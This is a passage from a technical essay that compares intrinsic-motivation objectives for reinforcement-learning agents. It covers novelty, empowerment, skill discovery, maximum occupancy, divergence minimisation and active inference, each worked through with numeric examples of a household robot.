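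Once the state includes the image on the screen, the noise attracts the robot again. The screen has 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures (about 10⁶⁰), so every frame is new. The switches also keep attracting the robot because the 100 lamps have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, even though it could predict each one. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a novelty signal that would not hold an agent at a screen flipping between a few preset images but could trap it forever at one that always shows new images.

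*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with one that learned by trying to reach a specified goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long as the goal-directed agent in a room with a noisy screen. It did what its signal rewarded, covering 91 percent of the states compared with the other agent's 36 percent, but many of those states were only noise. The screen did modest damage in this test, reducing the RND agent's success rate by about 11 percent and the goal-directed agent's by 8.

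Belikov points out a subtler fault, which arises because designers often rescale novelty within each batch of recent experience. The most novel episode in a batch then always gets a high score, even if every episode is becoming more repetitive, so the robot can keep collecting reward as its exploration shrinks.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much the robot's choice of action can affect what it observes:

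E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)],

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of the empty room, five actions lead to five different places, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It is the same in front of the random screen, because the pixels add 200 bits to both terms and cancel out. In the switch room the robot can reach 100 switches as well, which makes 105 distinguishable results and 6.71 bits.

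The robot therefore prefers the switches from the start and has no reason to leave them. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. The robot would switch to the puzzle only if solving it offered even more outcomes to choose from.

Computing the first term directly would require a model of every possible next image. It is easier to train an inverse model q that guesses the action from the states before and after it. The reward is then

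r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s),

where π is the robot's policy. On average this never exceeds the true empowerment. If the robot chooses among the 105 actions at random and the lamps always give its choice away, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/105), which is again 6.71 bits.

Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can miss the robot's influence completely. Belikov gives an example that applies to a puzzle box with two buttons. The robot decides at random whether to press the first button and then whether to press the second, and the box opens if it pressed exactly one. Each decision alone carries 0 bits of information about the result, but the two together determine it and carry 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over several steps solves this problem but takes a lot of computation, since ten steps in the switch room allow more than 10²⁰ sequences of actions.

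Continuous actions can also make empowerment infinite, as when the robot can set a dial to any position and read the position back with perfect precision. Designers therefore have to add noise or limit the precision.

### Skill discovery

*Diversity Is All You Need*, usually shortened to DIAYN, applies a similar idea to whole patterns of behaviour. At the start of each episode the robot draws a random label z, called a skill, and behaves according to it until the episode ends. A classifier q tries to guess the label from the states the robot visits, and the reward is

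r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

The full objective also encourages varied actions within each skill, so that the classifier has to recognise a skill by where the robot goes and not by its individual movements.

With four equally likely skills, the robot can earn log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/4) = 2 bits by going to a different room for each one, which would be a useful repertoire. But it can earn the same 2 bits by standing in a different corner of the empty room for each skill, and this is easier to learn. Belikov describes the same result for an agent in a circle, where the agent can divide the circle into slices and stay close to the centre. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner.

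Under DIAYN, the robot has no lasting preference among rooms where it can make its skills distinguishable. The noise offers no advantage because it doesn't reveal which skill the robot is using. Another drawback is that, by default, the objective discourages two skills from ending in the same state, although it is useful to know two ways of putting a spoon in a mug. It also doesn't specify when to use each skill or how to combine them.

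### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, worked out the mathematics of the variety objective behind the jumping "ant" described earlier. They call it the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state is the variety of actions and results that the robot can expect from there on:

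V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

The first entropy is high when the robot varies its actions, the second when the results of its actions are unpredictable, and α and β weight the two. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp{[β H(S′ | s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / α}.

The robot acts randomly but favours actions that keep more options open. Suppose it must choose between two rooms whose doors will lock behind it, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. One room allows five actions at every step and the other allows six. The robot will choose the room with six actions about 5.2 times (1.2⁹) as often as the other, because the small difference adds up over future steps.

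An objective that rewards randomness can produce purposeful behaviour. In one experiment, the agent lived in four connected rooms, each with some food, and died if it ran out of energy. It wandered through all the rooms when well fed and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source. In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to lure a cat around an obstacle to get at food. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise in up to 90 percent of cases.

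In the four-room building, the robot's preferred room depends on β. If β is zero, the robot prefers the switches, which give it 105 possible actions instead of five. If β is positive, the screen adds 200β bits at every step, and the robot prefers the screen to the switches once β is above about 0.02. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge a paradox similar to the preference for switches, in which a gambler at a giant roulette wheel with countless possible bets never stops playing.

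Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a room in which the agent moved at random whatever it did. The room attracted the agent more as β increased. It attracted the agent less when the agent gave more weight to the future, because an agent that cannot control its movements cannot reliably reach food. The danger of starving can therefore outweigh the appeal of noise, but a screen showing noise beside a charger would carry no such danger.

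The objective rewards variety whether or not it is new, so even long experience makes no difference to the reward. For the same reason, it doesn't directly reward learning. A robot that already knows how the puzzle works has as much reason to play with it as one that doesn't.

The principle does have a mathematical advantage over empowerment. The entropy of a long sequence of actions and states is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. The mutual information used in empowerment doesn't add up this way, as the two-button box shows.

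### Which signals can repair each other

The table sets out the rooms that each signal prefers, assuming that the robot can see the screen and has unlimited energy.

| Signal | Preferred room at first | After long experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | Noise and puzzle | Noise |
| Information gain about rules | Noise and puzzle | None |
| Learning progress | Puzzle | None |
| Counts or state entropy | Any unfamiliar room | Noise, then switches |
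| Empowerment | Switches | Switches, unless the solved puzzle offers more control |
| Skill discovery | None in particular | Any room where skills are easy to tell apart |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | Switches | Switches |
| Maximum occupancy, β above 0.02 | Noise | Noise |

Some of these signals can make up for each other's weaknesses, and Belikov suggests several combinations in a September 2026 research agenda. Prediction error and information gain are both high for an unfamiliar part of a map, but only prediction error is high for noise, so an agent that tracks both can discount the noise. Adding a novelty reward can push DIAYN's skills beyond the corners of the empty room and into the rest of the building. Empowerment takes too much computation over many small movements, but if each action is a whole skill, such as "go to the puzzle room", a few steps cover a long period.

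Combining novelty signals can also improve them. Never Give Up, the objective that did best in Keller and colleagues' Craftax tests, multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, so a place the agent has just visited scores low even if it is still rare overall.

Another fix works only when the intrinsic signal is a bonus added to a task reward. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests using prediction error as the potential in potential-based shaping, which rewards the robot for the change in error. If the error is 7 at the screen and 1 elsewhere, then without discounting the robot gets 6 for turning to the screen, 0 for continuing to watch and −6 for turning away, so it gains nothing by staring. But because these rewards cancel out over time, a robot with no task would have almost nothing to maximise.

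Combinations also bring back a familiar problem. Belikov imagines an agent that changes the pixels of an image. Empowerment alone would fill the image with something close to noise, since each pixel is easy to control. He therefore adds a reward for structure, meaning that one part of the image helps to predict another, along with a reward for diversity between images and a penalty for needless changes:

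R = α·empowerment + β·structure + γ·diversity − λ·cost.

The formula doesn't set the weights of its four terms. Someone has to choose them, much as the engineer of the dish-washing robot had to weigh broken plates against noise, although these terms are more general. Belikov also warns that the agent could still settle on repeated textures or barcodes.

He doubts that any change to the agent can stop it from camping on a toy, and proposes changing the environment instead. In his proposed experiments, every action uses energy, and a robot with little energy moves less accurately. Low energy reduces empowerment, so the robot has a reason to leave the switches and recharge. Competitors that disturb the toy or take it away might also help.

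One result suggests that energy limits alone won't be enough. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent that maximised five-step empowerment a limited energy supply in their four-room world. The agent left its preferred spot in the middle of a room when it needed food, then returned, and kept alternating between that spot and the food.

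## How could one formula yield learning, exploration and control together?

Belikov's formula adds up four signals, and someone has to choose their weights. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) instead start with a single quantity, the KL divergence between a target and what happens to an agent, and derive learning, exploration and control by splitting it into terms. The idea owes much to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the co-authors, who holds that perception and action serve the same objective.

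### What happens and what should happen

The framework divides a robot's uncertain variables into two groups. The inputs, x, are everything its sensors receive, past and future. The latents, z, are everything else, such as the robot's actions, its estimate of where the socks are and its beliefs about how drawers work.

The actual distribution, p(x,z), gives the probability of each combination of inputs and latents under the robot's present behaviour and beliefs. The target distribution, τ(x,z), gives the probability that each combination ought to have. The robot adjusts whatever it controls, meaning its policy and its beliefs, to make the divergence between the two as small as possible:

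D(p‖τ) = E[log p(x,z) − log τ(x,z)].

Hafner and colleagues call this the Action Perception Divergence. E is an average over what actually happens, so the robot can estimate it from experience.

The robot can reduce the divergence in two ways. If it sees a sock under the sofa, it can revise its belief that the floor is clear, which is perception. If the target makes a clear floor likely, it can also fetch the sock, which is action. Unusually, the target τ is therefore both the robot's model of past inputs and its preference over future ones. The robot can't change past inputs, so minimising the divergence for them is a standard way of fitting beliefs to data.

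### Two buttons and a lamp

A small example shows how much depends on the target. A robot can use one of two buttons, each with its own lamp. It chooses "on" or "off" with equal probability. The working button turns its lamp on or off as chosen. The useless button has no effect, and its lamp flickers at random. Here x is the lamp's state and z is the robot's choice of "on" or "off".

The working button produces the pairs on/on and off/off, each half the time. The useless one produces all four pairs, each a quarter of the time. Suppose first that the target is uniform, with a probability of 0.25 for every pair. The working button's divergence is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. The useless button matches the target exactly, so its divergence is 0. Lower divergence is better, so the robot picks the useless button.

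Now suppose the target gives 0.45 to each matching pair and 0.05 to each mismatch. The working button scores log₂(0.5/0.45), or about 0.15 bits. For the useless button, the score is

½ log₂(0.25/0.45) + ½ log₂(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.74 bits,

so the robot picks the working button.

| Target | Working button | Useless button | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 on every pair | 1 bit | 0 bits | Useless |
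| 0.45 on each match, 0.05 on each mismatch | 0.15 bits | 0.74 bits | Working |

The uniform target is factorised, meaning it treats the choice and the lamp as independent. The other target is expressive, because it can represent a connection between them. The formula is the same in both cases, so only the target determines whether the robot seeks control.

Even with the expressive target, the robot doesn't maximize its control. A third button that fails one time in ten would produce exactly the probabilities 0.45 and 0.05, so it would score 0 and beat the perfect button, even though it gives the robot less influence over the lamp.

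### Preferences and information

To find the familiar signals inside the divergence, write the actual distribution as p(z)p(x|z) and the target as τ(x)τ(z|x). Substituting these into the formula and regrouping gives

D(p‖τ) = E D(p(x|z)‖τ(x)) − E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)].

The preference term, before the minus sign, compares the inputs that follow from the latents with the inputs that are likely under the target. The information term, after the minus sign, measures how much better one can guess the latents after seeing the inputs, using the target to make the guess.

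Under the expressive target, the working button has a preference term of 1 bit, because the target has the lamp on half the time while each choice makes the lamp's state certain. Its information term is 0.85 bits, because seeing the lamp raises the probability assigned to the robot's actual choice from 0.5 to 0.9. Subtracting the information term from the preference term gives the score of 0.15. The useless button has a preference term of 0 and an information term of −0.74, because the target assigns high probability to guesses about the robot's choice that are wrong half the time. On average, the information term never exceeds the true mutual information, which is 1 bit for the working button and 0 for the useless one. Under the uniform target, the information term is 0 for both buttons.

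This split lies behind Hafner's distinction between static and adaptive objectives. But it can give the impression that minimising the divergence always increases the agent's influence, and it doesn't. The preference term contains the same mutual information with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show what remains:

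D(p‖τ) = D(p(x)‖τ(x)) + E D(p(z|x)‖τ(z|x)).

The robot has to match both the target's distribution of inputs and the target's pairing of latents with inputs. Neither requirement rewards influence for its own sake.

This matters when the robot learns part of the target from experience. In Hafner and colleagues' version of empowerment, the target includes a network that learns to guess actions from inputs. For the lamps, this network would learn to guess correctly for the working button and give 50–50 odds for the useless one. If the target still has each lamp on half the time, both buttons score 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer control. The rewards for empowerment and skill discovery in the previous section use only the information term, which avoids this tie. An agent that minimises the whole divergence may therefore behave differently from one that maximises a single term, even though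 the divergence contains those rewards as terms.

### Past and future

The remaining step separates what the robot has already seen from what it might see next. Let x_past be its inputs so far. The change from its original belief about the latents to its final one passes through its present belief:

log τ(z|x) − log p(z) = [log τ(z|x) − log p(z|x_past)] + [log p(z|x_past) − log p(z)].

Suppose the puzzle box could follow any of four equally likely rules, so the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Yesterday's lever pulls ruled out two of them, providing 1 bit of information. Pulling the left lever tomorrow would identify the correct rule and provide the other bit. The robot can gain the first bit only by drawing the right conclusion from its past records, which is learning, and the second only by acting, which is exploration. The same quantity, information about the rule, therefore measures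 both.

After one approximation, the whole divergence has an upper limit with four parts:

D(p‖τ) ≤ E D(p(z|x_past)‖τ(z)) − E[log τ(x_past|z) − log p(x_past)] + E D(p(x_future|x_past,z)‖τ(x_future|x_past)) − E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z|x_past)].

In order, these are simplicity, accuracy, control and information about the future. Simplicity keeps the robot's beliefs near its starting assumptions unless the data justify a change. Accuracy requires beliefs that explain past inputs. Simplicity and accuracy together are the usual objective for training a world model. Control brings future inputs closer to the preferred ones. The last part favours future inputs that reveal something about the latents, or latents, such as actions, that predictably affect the inputs.

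Hafner and colleagues conclude from this symmetry that an agent that learns a representation from past data should also look for data that will improve it. Otherwise the agent benefits from information that happens to arrive but does nothing to obtain more, and its objective changes over time. They also suggest training perception and action together on the full divergence, since most agents optimise the parts separately and so minimise only an upper bound on it.

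### One latent, one drive

Which signal emerges depends on which latents the designer includes. The table gives the results for expressive targets.

| Latent | Learning from the past | Drive towards the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the world | Representation learning | Information gain about the state |
| Parameters of the world model | Model learning | Information gain about the rules |
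| Actions | None | Empowerment |
| Skills | None | Skill discovery |

A robot that treats the state as a latent will open a cupboard to see what is inside. One that treats its model's parameters as a latent will pull the levers of the puzzle box to find out how they work. Treating actions or skills as latents adds nothing to learning from the past, because the robot already knows which ones it chose. The objective can include several latents, each of which adds its own terms. On their conference poster, Hafner and colleagues also list the policy's parameters as a latent, which gives the robot a reason to try things that show it how best to behave.

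With a factorised target, the action row changes. The robot then only keeps its actions varied, as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a common method that rewards an agent for random actions as well as for success at its task. That method's target also includes a copy of the environment's behaviour, which cancels the reward for seeing rare inputs. The robot therefore explores by varying its movements without regard to where they lead.

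The derivation helps find gaps as well as sort existing methods. Researchers usually measure empowerment over a fixed number of steps, but the divergence produces a version that covers the whole sequence of future actions and inputs. A robot using this version wouldn't overlook its influence over the two-button box. For skills, the framework suggests that an agent should seek out places where it can use many skills, as well as make each skill recognisable.

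### Finding a niche

If the target is a world model, the robot prefers inputs that the model can explain well. Summing τ(x,z) over all latents gives τ(x), the probability of a sequence of inputs under all settings of the model taken together, and this probability is high for such inputs. A robot that minimises the divergence tries to see each kind of input in proportion to τ(x), as far as the environment allows. Hafner and colleagues call the result a niche, by analogy with a species' place in nature. It is a range of situations that the robot can understand and return to after a disturbance.

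Matching a distribution is different from seeking its most probable outcome. Suppose the target gives a tidy floor a probability of 0.9 and an untidy one 0.1. A robot that only minimises surprise will keep the floor tidy every evening, because that is the most likely outcome. A robot that minimises divergence will leave it untidy one evening in ten, which brings the divergence to 0. Tidying every evening would give a divergence of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Millidge and colleagues showed the same difference using a target with two peaks. The surprise minimiser put almost all its probability on one sharp peak, while the divergence minimiser reproduced both. They also note that people often match probabilities too. When one option pays 90 percent of the time and another pays 10 percent, many people choose the poorer option about one time in ten.

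This is a drawback for a household robot. If the robot should always achieve a goal, the target distribution must put nearly all its probability on success, and in that limit Hafner and colleagues' objective becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

Matching does protect the robot from a trivial solution in which it sits in the dark because darkness is easy to predict. Millidge and colleagues trace this to the entropy of the inputs, which the divergence rewards and surprise minimisation does not. That entropy has two sources:

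H(X) = H(X|Z) + I(X;Z).

The robot can learn from the mutual information, and the rest is noise. The formula rewards both, so whether a robot ends up at the screen of 200 random pixels depends on the target. If the target makes every possible image equally likely, the screen is ideal, since almost all possible images look like noise. If the target is a good model that treats the pixels as random, each frame adds 200 bits of entropy and 200 bits of surprise, which cancel out, so the noise makes no difference. A surprise minimiser counts only the 200 bits of surprise, so it leaves the screen.

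Hafner and colleagues argue that a more expressive world model assigns high probability to more sequences of inputs, so the robot's niche grows. To occupy a large niche, the robot has to explore, understand and control much of its surroundings. They conclude that powerful world models could make adaptive agents possible "while rendering task rewards optional".

The argument is plausible for general competence, since a robot that could inhabit a whole house in this way would have learned how its doors, drawers and appliances work. It is much weaker for chores. A good world model predicts untidy rooms as well as tidy ones, and the better it predicts both, the less reason the robot has to tidy up. A more expressive model enlarges the niche by making the target less selective, but a goal requires a selective target. Within the framework, a designer can add a goal by multiplying the model by exp(r),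 where r is a task reward. An agent can do something interesting without a task reward, but someone still has to add a preference if they want it to pick up the socks.

### How much does the formula explain?

Hafner and colleagues describe their findings as conceptual, and the paper has no experiments. Its derivations show that successful methods, developed separately, fit the same pattern. This supports the framework as a description of those methods, but it doesn't show that minimising the full divergence would work better than using any one of them. The researchers leave the proposed link between expressive models and intelligent behaviour for future research.

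A description this general can also fit failures. If a robot watches the random screen forever, and the target is whatever distribution its behaviour produces, then the divergence is zero and the robot is perfectly optimal. The same is true of a robot that tidies and of one that throws socks out of the window. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". Without restrictions on the target, no behaviour could count against the theory.

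The formula therefore leaves most of the design open. Someone has to choose the target and decide which latents to include. Millidge and colleagues likewise observe that probabilistic inference contains no concept of a goal, so they add a separate "desire distribution" in their analysis. The KL divergence is also a choice, since other measures of distance would produce different behaviour whenever the agent cannot reach the target.

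Results may also depend on how the agent estimates the information terms, which it can't compute exactly in a realistic environment. Keller and colleagues found that many methods based on state entropy, empowerment or skills beat random exploration when the agent had joint sensors but gave no benefit in Craftax, where it saw images. They suspect that the methods based on empowerment and skills suffered because estimates of mutual information scale badly to inputs as large as images, a problem that a designer couldn't have foreseen from the unifying formula.

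The best reply is that the framework was meant to map the possible objectives. On TalkRL in 2025, Hafner said he had wanted to know the whole space so that researchers wouldn't have to search it blindly. He considers the mathematics finished and the practical side unfinished, and sees Plan2Explore and Director, a later agent that also learns to reach goals, as small working examples of parts of the framework. The paper's presentation moved in this direction too. In the abstract of the 2020 workshop version, Hafner and colleagues announced "a unified objective" for intelligent agents. The February 2022 revision of *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* instead offers a way of categorising objectives, on a spectrum from narrow task rewards to general information-seeking.

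The framework is a good way to organize possible objectives. It requires designers to state their target, and it shows why an agent with only one of these drives lacks the others. But it doesn't determine which target they should choose, so it doesn't supply the single objective that would replace reward functions.

### Variety under constraints

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, proposes a different common principle. In his account, intrinsically motivated agents keep their options as varied as possible within certain limits, and the various theories differ mainly in the limits. Empowerment is the clearest case. Its formula can be written as

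I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agent's action and O is what it observes afterwards. The agent varies its actions, which raises H(A), but only in ways that its observations reveal, which keeps H(A|O) low. With the lamps, this constraint takes away the useless button's entire score.

Kiefer argues that even the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety without any stated limit, has a hidden one. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, death ends all variety, but when a real agent dies, its body breaks down and the parts disperse, which increases entropy. An agent that valued every kind of entropy should therefore find death attractive. An agent following the principle avoids death only because its designer has divided the world in advance into the agent's actions and everything else, and counts variety only while the agent can still act.

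The objection is sound. It doesn't affect the simulations, because their designers were entitled to make that distinction, but it undermines the idea that survival follows from variety alone. A cleaning robot that counted every arrangement of its surroundings as variety might score well by smashing dishes, and perhaps by breaking itself.

Kiefer's principle and the Action Perception Divergence are closer than they look. Hafner and colleagues note that their divergence can also be written as

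D(p‖τ) = E[−log τ(x,z)] − H(X,Z),

which is the average surprise under the target minus the entropy of everything in the system. Minimising it means maximising entropy while the target penalises unwanted outcomes. In the lamp example, the useless button always has 1 bit more entropy than the working one. The uniform target penalises both buttons equally, so the useless one wins. The expressive target penalises the useless button by an extra 1.58 bits, which more than cancels its advantage. What Kiefer calls a constraint does much the same work as the target.

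Kiefer's version makes it clearer that variety needs limits, and it allows those limits to change through learning or evolution. But it leaves their content just as open. At its most general, his argument extends to the whole universe, where entropy can only increase, so all agents maximise it on the longest timescale. A principle that broad is compatible with both a tidy and an untidy living room, so a robot would need a far more specific constraint to make it tidy up.

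## How does active inference turn goals into expectations, and is that still a reward?

With both Hafner's target and Kiefer's constraints, someone still has to decide what the agent should bring about. In active inference, a theory that Friston and others first developed to explain the brain, the agent tries to bring about what it expects. A tidying robot, for example, would expect the floor to be tidy. When it sees a sock there, its expectation is wrong, and it can correct the mismatch by picking up the sock.

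*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as a form of control that needs no explicit reward function. That is literally true, but somebody still has to specify the robot's expectation of a tidy floor, and the numbers that express it contain the same information as a reward.

### Free energy and the dark room

Suppose the robot's camera picks up a dark shape under the sofa. Beforehand, the robot thought there was a 50 percent chance of a sock there. A sock would produce such a shape 80 percent of the time and a bare floor 20 percent of the time, so the correct new belief is 80 percent. With thousands of possible causes, the exact calculation takes too long. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state s and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

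F = D(Q(s)‖P(s)) − E[log P(o|s)].

P(s) is the belief before the observation o, and P(o|s) is the probability of that observation in each state. The two terms, complexity and accuracy, correspond to the simplicity and accuracy parts of the Action Perception Divergence. F is 1.32 bits if the robot leaves its belief at 50 percent, and it falls to 1 bit if the robot raises its belief to 80 percent. No belief can make F lower than this, because 1 bit is the surprise of the observation.

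To reduce its surprise further, the robot has to change what it sees. According to Friston's free energy principle, living things keep free energy low both by revising their beliefs and by acting on the world. A fish, for example, stays in water, where its sensations are typical for a fish.

The best-known objection to minimising surprise is that the easiest way to do it is to stay in a dark, silent room. The Action Perception Divergence avoids this problem because, unlike surprise minimisation alone, it also rewards varied inputs. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) tested SMiRL, an agent rewarded for staying in states that are likely given its recent experience. In a maze, it reached the exit in about 1 percent of episodes even during its best stretch of training.

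Furutanpey and Dustdar recount that Friston and two co-authors answered the objection in 2012 by pointing to the expectations that come with an animal's body and way of life. Being hungry in a dark room is a very surprising situation for a human. Similarly, a designer could give the robot a 90 percent expectation of a lit, tidy room, 9 percent for a lit, untidy one and 1 percent for darkness. Each look at a dark room then produces 6.64 bits of surprise, compared with 0.15 for a lit, tidy one.

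The reply works, but it changes what the probabilities mean. If a room is usually untidy, a 90 percent expectation that it will be tidy is a bad forecast. The designer chose that number because somebody wants the room to be tidy. A probability distribution that encodes a goal in this way is called a preference prior.

### Expected free energy and its two readings

When an agent plans, it has no observation yet to put into F. Active inference therefore uses a second quantity, the expected free energy, to compare plans. For each plan a, the agent predicts future states and observations, Q(o,s|a). With C(o) as the preference prior over observations, the expected free energy is

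G(a) = E[log Q(s|a) − log C(o,s)], where C(o,s) = C(o)Q(s|o,a).

The average is over the predicted states and observations. Substituting the second expression into the first gives

G(a) = −E[log C(o)] − E[log Q(s|o,a) − log Q(s|a)].

The first average, E[log C(o)], is the pragmatic value, which is higher when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the state. Since the agent minimises G, it tries to increase both.

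Information gain is the mutual information between states and observations, so it also equals H(O|a) − H(O|S,a). Putting this into G produces the other common reading:

G(a) = D(Q(o|a)‖C(o)) + H(O|S,a).

The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

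Suppose the socks are equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and the robot has no preference between them. With the lamp on, its camera always shows the correct drawer. In the dark, it shows the wrong drawer one time in ten, so a look provides only 0.53 bits of information.

| Plan | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look with the lamp on | −1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
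| Look in the dark | −1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

Both readings give the same scores, and the robot turns on the lamp.

The objective also handles the screen of 200 random pixels better than a plain divergence does. If the robot has no preference among images, the screen has no risk and 200 bits of ambiguity, while a blank wall has 200 bits of risk and no ambiguity. The totals are equal, so the robot has no reason to prefer the screen to the wall. This holds only if the robot's model treats the pixels as noise and not as a hidden state worth learning about.

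*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) includes a third term, novelty, which rewards observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. This is the information gain about rules that drew a robot to the puzzle box. An active inference agent still has its preference prior after solving the puzzle, so it can go back to tidying.

Active inference therefore covers learning, exploration and goal pursuit, which is more than any single signal covered. But it uses two formulas, F for perception and G for planning, and researchers have long disputed how they are related.

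### Where does the information gain come from?

Supporters long presented expected free energy as the natural extension of free energy to the future. They argued that an agent that must minimise free energy should expect to choose plans that will keep it low. Curiosity, which engineers usually add as a bonus, would then follow from the same principle as perception.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out the extension and got a different result. They kept the terms of the variational free energy and averaged over predicted observations, since the real ones are not yet available. The result can be written

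F_future(a) = −E[log C(o|s)] + information gain.

The information gain now has a plus sign, so it counts against a plan. In perception, this term is the complexity, which keeps an agent from changing its beliefs more than the data justify. In planning, it makes the agent prefer observations that won't change its beliefs. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the direct extension discourages exploration.

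In the drawer example the effect is milder. The lamp raises the information penalty from 0.53 to 1 bit but removes 0.47 bits of ambiguity, so both plans score 1 bit and the robot has no reason to turn on the lamp. Subtracting the information gain from each score gives the expected free energy, which is 0 bits with the lamp and 0.47 bits without it. Millidge and colleagues show that the original score and the expected free energy always differ by exactly the information gain, so the curiosity in expected free energy is there "by construction".

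They don't object to using expected free energy, but they propose an alternative with a clearer rationale, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. This divergence contains the same information gain. Unlike expected free energy, it also reduces to the variational free energy once the observation is known, so one formula could serve for both perception and planning. But it also contains a term that rewards noisy observations. In the two-drawer example, this term cancels the ambiguity, so both plans score 0 and the lamp again makes no difference. The Action Perception Divergence has the same problem, since its reward for influence can cancel out too.

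In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive all four versions of expected free energy in the literature from a single definition. Two are the readings above. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, and the fourth combines the entropy of future states with a term called expected energy.

If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four versions can be recovered, although the third and fourth are only upper bounds on that sum. But nobody has rigorously justified this definition. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a justification, based on an agent that reaches its preferred states, but only the third and fourth versions follow from it.

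Even the more successful derivation restricts what the agent may prefer. Suppose a noisy sensor reads "tidy" 60 percent of the time in a tidy room and 40 percent of the time in an untidy one. A designer who wants "tidy" readings 80 percent of the time cannot get them, because even a permanently tidy room produces them only 60 percent of the time. In a similar numerical example, Champion and colleagues solve for the matching preference over states and get 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities.

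A robot can still work with such a preference, since the designer can choose one version and use it alone. Problems arise when the designer combines preferences over states with preferences over observations, or assumes that two versions are interchangeable. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect, but if a system learns its own internal states, the designer may not know which state represents "tidy". Friston and others have found conditions under which all four versions agree, but these require almost perfect sensing, which leaves little ambiguity to resolve.

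Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes expected free energy as given and compares it with an ideal reward maximiser, or Bayes-optimal agent. This agent also seeks information, but only for the reward it will bring. For example, it turns on the lamp if finding the socks sooner is worth the effort.

Standard active inference plans as though the agent won't be able to update its beliefs later, so it ignores the benefit of doing so. The information-gain term in expected free energy partly makes up for this. Wei proves that adding the term lowers an upper limit on how far the agent falls short of the ideal. The proof assumes, among other things, that every step provides at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information, which is a lot for a robot in a familiar house. The result is a reasonable defence of expected free energy as a planning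 shortcut, but its measure of success is how much reward the agent collects.

### A preference prior is a reward on another scale

Any reward r(o) can be turned into a preference prior by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

C(o) = exp[r(o)] / Σ exp[r(o′)].

The sum runs over all possible observations o′. Taking logarithms recovers the reward, apart from a constant:

ln C(tidy) − ln C(untidy) = r(tidy) − r(untidy).

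A preference of 0.9 for a tidy floor and 0.1 for an untidy one is therefore equivalent to a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Adding a constant to both rewards, such as changing 2.2 and 0 to 102.2 and 100, produces the same preference prior. The constant also doesn't affect how an agent compares plans of equal length, because it adds the same amount to each.

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) multiply the reward by a number β before exponentiating it. As β grows, the preference prior puts nearly all its probability on the states with the highest reward. In the limit, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that leaves the most varied future states open.

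Even then, the standard planning method is guaranteed to find the best policy only when planning one step ahead. It compares complete sequences of actions, including later moves the agent would reject once it saw where it was. A newer method, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the end and assumes the agent will choose well at each later step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method can maximise reward over any finite number of steps, provided the agent already knows how its actions change the world.

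Active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, given the right preferences and planning method. A designer who can write down either a preference prior or a reward can also write down the other.

### Peek or eat

Expected free energy's main apparent advantage over an ordinary reward is that it measures goals and curiosity in the same unit, but this doesn't settle how much a goal is worth.

Imagine a mouse with time for one action. It can eat a seed, which teaches it nothing, or peek into a tunnel to find out which of two equally likely branches is blocked. Peeking provides 1 bit of information, or 0.69 nats, but no food. Suppose the mouse's preference prior gives food 0.9 and no food 0.1, with no preference about the tunnel. The scores are

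G(eat) = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11

G(peek) = −ln 0.1 − 0.69 ≈ 1.61,

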